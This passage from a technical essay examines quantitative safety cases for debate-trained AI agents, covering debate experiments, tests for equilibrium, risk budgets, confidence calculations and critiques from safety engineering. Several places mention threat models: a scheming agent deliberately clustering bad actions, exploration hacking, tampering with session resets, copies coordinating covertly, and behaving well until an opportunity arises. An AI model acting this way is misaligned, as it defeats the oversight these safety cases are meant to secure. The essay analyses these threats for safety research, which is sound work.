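Another team's 2026 experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, also measured debate against a floor (a judge with no critic) and a ceiling (rewards from the answer key). With a weak judge, the accuracy of the proposed solutions rose and ended between the two. But the judge became less accurate, because the critic learned to attack every solution harshly and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. Kenton and colleagues note that the model could already solve most of the easier problems before training. The comparison also used a single random seed.

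Solutions can improve even while their judge gets worse. Suppose the judge at first accepts 80% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and later accepts only 30% and 10%. If 70% of the solutions are correct both times, the judge's accuracy falls from 74% to 48%. The proposer still has a reason to be right, because a correct solution still earns more than a wrong one. The solutions' rising accuracy would be hard to use in a safety case, because on real research questions the developer would see only the judge's verdicts.

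In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried the prover-estimator game that the safety case is based on. The claims were answers to questions about long passages, and a stronger language model checked the final subclaim. Most of their analysis concerns players with one billion parameters, though they also tried players with three and eight billion.

Neither player clearly learned. The KL divergence between the prover and its starting model barely changed, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative in the smallest model and close to zero in the larger ones. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 0.5.

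Guan and Hou's evidence is too weak to show that the failure is structural and that equilibrium incentives do not translate into strategies that models can learn, as they argue. In the main experiment, training lasted at most 100 iterations and the prover's weights changed only every fifth one, which allows about 20 updates. That barely moves the prover from its starting point, so the experiment does not test what the incentives lead to. The paper lists small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards among its limitations, and any of these could have prevented learning even with good incentives.

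One follow-up they propose would help separate the explanations. It trains the estimator in advance and then freezes it, so that the prover has a fixed target. If the prover still could not learn to exploit obvious mistakes, the problem would be the training method or the model. If it learned against a frozen estimator but not against one that was still training, the interaction between the players would be the more likely cause.

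### Testing a debate for equilibrium

In Buhl and colleagues' safety case, the equilibrium is between policies, not between moves in a single debate, so one lost debate is no evidence against it. The developer has to check whether a different policy would do better on average over all the questions.

Suppose Alice wins 50% of her debates. The developer freezes her and trains Bob further, and her win rate falls to 42%. Bob could therefore gain at least eight percentage points by changing his strategy. If the safety case allows a gain of only one point, the claim of an approximate equilibrium is false. If Alice's win rate does not change, the developer has learned only that this particular search failed to find a better strategy for Bob. Bob should have his own weights for this test, because otherwise training him would change Alice too.

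Freezing Alice tests only half of the duality gap. She might win 30% of debates against every Bob that the developer can train, when a different policy would have won 60%. To check for that, the developer also has to freeze Bob and train Alice.

The theorem for prover-estimator debate assumes that the prover commits to a policy first and the estimator then responds to it. A fair test of an alternative prover would therefore have to train a new estimator against it. Otherwise, the alternative might win only because the old estimator had not been trained against it, so each candidate prover would need its own training run. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a list of research problems, leaves open whether different assumptions about the players' limited reasoning would change the equilibria of the debate game.

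### Exploration guarantees

All of these searches use training to look for a better policy, so they can miss one if training explores too little. A model might avoid exploring behaviour that training would reward, which is why the safety case requires exploration guarantees.

Buhl and colleagues see an advantage in stating the problem this way. The developer does not have to define scheming or find out what the model wants, only whether a better-rewarded policy was within reach. They suggest several places to look for evidence:

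- A second model could learn to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Repeated sampling from a model that the developer trusts could give a rough minimum for what the trained model should have found.
- Analysis of the model's internal workings could help to show whether training stopped at an equilibrium or because exploration failed.
- The structure of the weights, studied with tools from singular learning theory, could point to extra training data that would have an unusually large effect on reward.
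- Experiments on models that researchers have deliberately made to explore badly could show how well countermeasures work.

None of these is a guarantee yet. The frozen-Alice test, which Buhl and colleagues also suggest, has the same weakness as the searches that failed against KataGo. A prediction model would have to be accurate about strategies that nobody has seen, which is hard to check. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect the developer to need new methods for examining a model's internals.

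Even a guarantee of exploration would help only if the reward were sound. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, the critic explored well, and this made the debates worse. The developer therefore needs separate evidence that the judge rewards correct answers, even when a player is trying hard to mislead it.

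## Combining the measurements into a quantitative argument

Whether a measured gap counts as small depends on the harm the developer wants to prevent, so the calculation starts with that harm and works back to the largest acceptable gap.

### From tolerated harm to a permitted gap

Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions before a reset, serious harm requires at least five bad actions, and the developer tolerates a 1% risk of that harm. If one action in 1,000 is bad on average, the expected number of bad actions before a reset is 1.

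If bad actions occur independently, their number approximately follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of five or more is

1 − e^(−1) (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) ≈ 0.0037,

or about 0.4%. That is within the limit. But an agent with the same average error rate could behave perfectly in 80% of sessions and take exactly five bad actions in the other 20%. The risk of harm would then be 20%, which is also the figure that Markov's inequality gives: 1,000 × 0.001 / 5.

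| Pattern of bad actions | Risk of harm at an error rate of 0.001 | Highest error rate for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.4% | 0.0013 |
| Clustered in the worst way | 20% | 0.00005 |

Errors can cluster by accident, for instance when one early misunderstanding spoils many later actions, and a scheming agent would cluster them on purpose. Unless the developer can rule out both kinds of clustering, the error rate has to be 0.00005 or lower.

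Suppose the developer estimates the capacity gap at 0.004 nats per response, the estimation gap at 0.010 and the optimization gap at 0.006, and treats each action as one response. The excess loss is their sum, 0.020 nats. If the ideal system never acts badly, the bound on forbidden acts allows the agent an error rate of up to 0.0198. To guarantee an error rate of at most 0.00005, the excess loss would have to be at most about 0.00005 nats, so it is 400 times too large. Closing two of the gaps completely would not be enough, because even the smallest gap is 80 times that limit.

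Shortening the sessions would not make the argument work either. Harm cannot require more bad actions than the total number of actions in the session, so Markov's bound on the probability of harm is never lower than the error rate, which is 2% here.

### What else the budget has to cover

The ideal system may make mistakes of its own. The debate theorem, for example, permits a small error rate at equilibrium. Suppose the ideal system acts badly at a rate of 0.00003, which uses 60% of the allowance. The permitted gap then shrinks by more than 90%, from 0.00005 to about 0.0000047 nats, because a small divergence is enough to raise a rate that is already above zero.

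The budget also assumes that the developer measured the gap on situations the agent will meet. Sessions produced by an ideal system would contain no bad actions, so a gap measured on them bounds how often the agent takes a first bad action, but not what it does next. In the worst case, four more bad actions follow immediately, and the permitted gap falls to 0.00001 nats per action.

The number of bad actions needed for harm is a guess, so Buhl and colleagues suggest giving it a probability distribution. If the developer is 90% sure the number is five but thinks there is a 10% chance that one action would be enough, the permitted error rate drops to 0.000036.

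Risk also grows with the number of sessions. With a 1% risk in each of 100 independent sessions, the chance of harm in at least one is 63%. Keeping the risk for the whole series to 1% would require an error rate of 0.0000005. The debate sketch relies on resets to keep errors from accumulating across sessions, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might tamper with the reset, and that separate copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same underlying system.

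### Confidence limits, and the chance that the argument is wrong

The figures of 0.004, 0.010 and 0.006 are estimates, so a cautious developer would replace each with a 99% upper confidence limit, say 0.006, 0.013 and 0.011 nats. By the *union bound*, the chance that at least one limit is too low is no more than the sum of the separate chances, which is 3%. The total gap is therefore at most 0.030 nats with at least 97% confidence, whether or not the measurement errors are independent.

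That is too little confidence for a tolerated risk of 1%. If a limit fails, the developer has no bound on the harm, so the whole 3% has to count as risk. Reserving a fifth of the 1% for measurement errors would mean that each of the three limits has to hold with about 99.93% confidence, and it would lower the permitted error rate to 0.00004. (This treats a confidence level as a probability, which is a simplification. A 99% limit comes from a procedure that is right 99% of the time, which is not quite the same as a 99% chance that this particular limit is right.)

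Confidence limits of this kind account for sampling error, but not for the possibility that a fitted curve has the wrong form or that a theorem's assumption is false. Suppose the developer gives 90% weight to a formula that puts the optimization gap at 0.006 nats and 10% to one that puts it at 0.5 nats. The weighted average is 0.055 nats, about nine times the first formula's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the second formula, which the developer thinks is probably wrong.

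Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula for including such doubts:

R = P × R(argument correct) + (1 − P) × R(argument wrong),

where R is the risk and P is the probability that the argument is correct. Suppose the risk is 0.5% if the argument is correct and 20% if it is wrong, and the developer is 95% sure of it. The overall risk is about 1.5%. Better measurements could not reduce it below 1%, because that much comes from the 5% chance of a faulty argument. A developer who assumes that harm is certain when the argument is wrong would need to be 99.5% sure of it to keep the overall risk at 1%.

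That much confidence in the debate argument seems unjustified now, because Buhl and colleagues have no evidence yet that tiny changes in the probabilities of subclaims leave the conclusion unchanged, which is one of the argument's conditions.

### Diagnostics that fail together

When several diagnostics suggest that a run has converged, their error rates can be multiplied only if their errors are independent. Suppose that a flat loss curve, agreement between seeds and a fitted asymptote close to the current loss each have a 10% chance of appearing in a run that has not converged. If these errors were independent, all three would appear in only 1 in 1,000 such runs.

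But a plateau before further learning can produce all three signs at once. If 5% of unconverged runs are on such a plateau, at least 5% of unconverged runs will pass all three diagnostics. If a run initially seemed equally likely to have converged or not, and converged runs always pass, then passing all three leaves about a 5% chance that the run has not converged, instead of 0.1%. Adding more diagnostics with the same weakness would barely reduce this chance. Adding a search for better weights that still works on a plateau would cut it to about 1%, even if the search fails one time in five.

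Bloomfield and Rushby consider the same problem for two kinds of evidence about a program, testing and automated analysis of its code. If the developer has 95% confidence from one and 90% from the other, and their errors are independent, multiplying the 5% and 10% doubts leaves 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence. If each source gives 49% confidence, the same rule gives 74%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%, depending on how much the sources overlap.

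If the developer is only 90% sure that the sources are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%. That seems too harsh, since the stronger source alone gave 95%. If the only doubt is about independence, the developer can give 90% weight to 99.5% and 10% weight to the stronger source's 95%, which yields at least 99%. Multiplying is safer when the evidence would be irrelevant if the condition in doubt failed.

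A high final figure can also come mostly from the starting assumption. In another of their examples, a correct program passes its tests 98.5% of the time and an incorrect one passes 33% of the time, because the answer key for the tests may be wrong. Passing raises the probability that the program is correct from 98.5% to 99.5%, so the developer was almost as confident before testing. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they invented the inputs.

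### Trials of confidence methods

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) set out a general method for building safety cases and similar arguments. Its measure of confidence depends on how many *defeaters* (doubts that could undermine a claim) the developer has considered and resolved, and how severe they were. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate probabilities only after every defeater has been resolved or shown to pose a negligible risk. By that rule, the debate sketch is not ready for a probability estimate, because exploration hacking is an unresolved defeater.

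Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried the method on a small part of an argument about cyberattacks. The claim was that the developer would detect any new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. It depended on seven components, all of which had to hold. Multiplying the seven illustrative confidence levels gave about 20% confidence in the claim, and adding up the doubts left zero. Reaching 95% would require about 99.3% confidence in each component, which Barrett and colleagues thought would be extremely difficult.

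They also found two problems with the arithmetic. The same staff and budget might support several components, so these could fail together. Adding any uncertain claim also lowers the total, so a more thorough argument can score lower.

To get the individual probabilities, Barrett and colleagues tested a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 kinds of expert. The panel answered 100 yes-or-no Metaculus forecasting questions whose answers were already known, revising its forecasts over up to five rounds. It was better calibrated than the human forecasters on this set, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. Panels that disagreed more also tended to be wrong more often, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.053).

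A hundred questions are too few to test whether anyone is calibrated at 99.3%, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss fewer than one on average. The 50 copies also share the model's errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people would be.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend simply multiplying confidences or adding up doubts for most arguments. Their newer rules give more credit where separate lines of evidence support the same claim. But multiplication is still right for Barrett and colleagues' example, because each step depends on the one before. The debate sketch has the same structure. If the developer has 97% confidence in each of its four key claims, given the ones before it, the overall confidence is 89%. Reaching 99% overall would require about 99.75% in each.

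An older objection is that nobody has shown such numbers are trustworthy. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found that proponents usually offered one example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or historical study. They also constructed cases where the methods gave implausible answers. Under one method, cutting confidence in the completeness of a hazard list from 85% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

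Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would reject such an argument as unsound before calculating anything. That answers the counterexamples, but their report also relies on worked examples, so the complaint about missing trials still applies.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A developer who tests an agent directly can avoid some of these invented probabilities. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor must assign a probability to every possible failure rate before testing. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a few of these judgments. It then uses the *worst-case prior*, the set of starting beliefs that fits those judgments and gives the lowest confidence after testing (*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, 2022). *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference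 Problems* (2025) notes that the result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the assessor specifies more of the prior.

For example, suppose the developer needs an error rate below 0.00005 and is 75% sure before testing that it is at most 0.000005. The worst-case prior puts the 75% at exactly 0.000005 and the other 25% just above 0.00005. After n independent tests without a failure, confidence in the required rate is at least

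0.75 (1 − 0.000005)ⁿ / [0.75 (1 − 0.000005)ⁿ + 0.25 (1 − 0.00005)ⁿ].

It reaches 99% after about 78,000 tests.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, showed that if the assessor doubts that the tests are independent, more tests without a failure at first raise confidence in the system and then lower it. In their model, one failure can make another more likely, so an unreliable system may work for a long time and then fail repeatedly. A long run without failures therefore starts to suggest that failures come in clusters and the tests have not yet hit one.

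If the system might be perfect, confidence does not fall, but it may level off below the target. With a 70% prior chance of perfection and a 5% chance that failures cluster, no number of clean tests can raise the guaranteed confidence above about 93%. A few isolated failures can help because they are evidence against clustering, but each one also greatly increases the amount of testing needed. Salako and Zhao advise assessors to check, before testing, whether their starting confidence is high enough for at least some possible result to be sufficient.

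These methods count failures, so they work only where someone can recognize a failure, and people often can't do that with debate-trained research agents. Failures may also cluster, because an agent might behave well until it sees an opportunity to misbehave.

### Keeping the gap small after release

A gap measured at the end of training may grow once the agent gets new kinds of questions. In the debate sketch, the developer therefore keeps training the agent during deployment, using debates to evaluate every answer and action and retraining every k steps with the same reward as before. Finished research papers get a stricter check, in which the developer trains a copy of the model as a checker and has it debate each paper several times. The developer uses a paper only if it passes every time. If each debate independently missed a false paper 10% of the time, all five of five debates would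 miss it once in 100,000 times. This calculation doesn't hold if the judge cannot recognize the flaw, because every debate will then miss it.

This approach works only when the stakes are low, meaning that a few decisions can do only a little damage. The idea comes from Paul Christiano's 2021 post *Low stakes alignment*. When the stakes are low, the developer does not have to anticipate every new situation. The agent may do badly for a while when its inputs change, but it adapts as it trains on the new data, and its mistakes in the meantime do little damage.

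Buhl and colleagues express this as a bound on *regret*, the amount by which the total outcome falls short of what an aligned system would have achieved:

O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

Here ρ is the largest loss any one decision can cause, k is the number of steps between updates, T is the total number of decisions, and ε′ is the error rate at the equilibrium reached in training. The O means the bound holds up to an unspecified constant factor.

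The term ρk√T is the loss incurred while adapting. It rises with k because mistakes continue until the next update. It grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision shrinks over time. The term ρε′T is the loss from errors that remain at equilibrium despite retraining. Its average per decision stays at ρε′ however long the deployment lasts.

With the constant set to 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 0.00005, the two costs, in units of one worst-case decision, are:

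| Decisions | Cost of adapting | Cost of remaining errors | Total per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 316 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.010 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.0011 |

The bound on average damage per action falls over time, but the bound on total damage keeps growing. With ten actions between updates, the bound over 1,000 actions allows as much damage as 316 worst-case actions, when five would cause serious harm. The agent could take all five before the first update. Updating after every action would reduce the total only to 32. The formula is useful where harm builds up gradually, but it cannot replace a limit on the number of bad actions in each session.

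Continued training also creates new work for the developer, because each update changes the model slightly and the gap measured before release gradually goes out of date. Buhl and colleagues warn that the agent may become more capable during deployment and find ways to do harm in fewer actions, which would tighten the whole budget.

### The critique from safety engineering

Engineers have used safety cases for decades in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and some of them object to how AI researchers have adapted them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that safety cases for advanced AI focus too heavily on the decision to release a finished system. In safety engineering, the case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of use. Aircraft engines, for example, are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development,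 and tests before release are only one step.

Feakins and colleagues also have more specific complaints. One published AI safety case template supports a claim directly with evidence, without an argument to connect them. Some researchers define catastrophic harm by thresholds such as billions of dollars in damage, which leaves it unclear whether the same fault counts as a hazard when it does less damage. Dividing the case into parts, such as a separate one for pretraining, can hide how early choices affect later risks. Feakins and colleagues recommend keeping a log of hazards, recording what the developer did about each one, and naming someone who decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

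AI researchers have their own objections to safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt argued that safety cases make developers reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues objected that a developer can stop testing after confirming one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues reply that these problems come from writing the case at the end of development. A traditional safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development, and testing continues after release.

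The AI researchers could reasonably reply that a large neural network is too unlike an aircraft engine for the old methods to work. Feakins and colleagues partly agree, since they expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly on such systems. Some of the criticism also doesn't apply to the debate sketch, because its main evidence is about how the agent was trained, and the agent's training continues after release. But Buhl and colleagues do give much less attention to the developer's organization and earlier design choices.

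For measuring convergence, the critique is right about timing. A developer who waits until the end of training cannot go back and keep a test set clean, include a task with a known optimum in the training data, or save checkpoints at a constant learning rate. A second pretraining run is still possible then, but only if it was budgeted for.

### Stopping rules and thresholds

A diagnostic becomes much less reliable if the developer stops the run as soon as it looks good. Suppose the true gap stays at 0.010 nats throughout, each measurement has a standard error of 0.003, and the developer stops at the first reading below 0.005. A single reading has about a 5% chance of being that low, but over 50 independent readings, the chance that at least one is that low is 91%.

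A fresh measurement after stopping would correct this, because its average would still be 0.010. Alternatively, the developer can fix the number of readings in advance and split the 5% chance of error between them, as with repeated held-out tests. A reading would then have to be below about 0.0007, instead of 0.005, to show that the gap is below 0.010.

Fresh data do not help if the stopping rule ends training at the wrong time. A rule that ends training when the loss has not improved for 10,000 steps will end it on the first plateau of that length, even a temporary one. The developer can guard against this by planning to continue training for a fixed number of steps, for example by doubling the run, and using the result whatever it is.

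Thresholds need the same treatment, because a developer who has already measured 0.020 nats will be tempted to argue that harm takes more bad actions than originally thought, or that errors are probably independent. Treating errors as independent raises the permitted error rate about 26-fold without changing the model. Bowling and colleagues could derive their threshold for poker from the stakes and the length of a human lifetime, but Barrett and colleagues know of no equivalent standard for advanced AI, and *Assurance 2.0* leaves the numbers to the people who use it.

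Before training, the developer therefore has to write down the length of a session, how many bad actions would cause harm, the tolerated risk, the share of that risk reserved for each measurement and assumption, and how many times anyone will check. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company also look for defeaters, because a team that wants to release its system tends to favour evidence that the system is safe. Outside reviewers could also hold the written thresholds, so that the developer could change them later only for a reason the reviewers accept.
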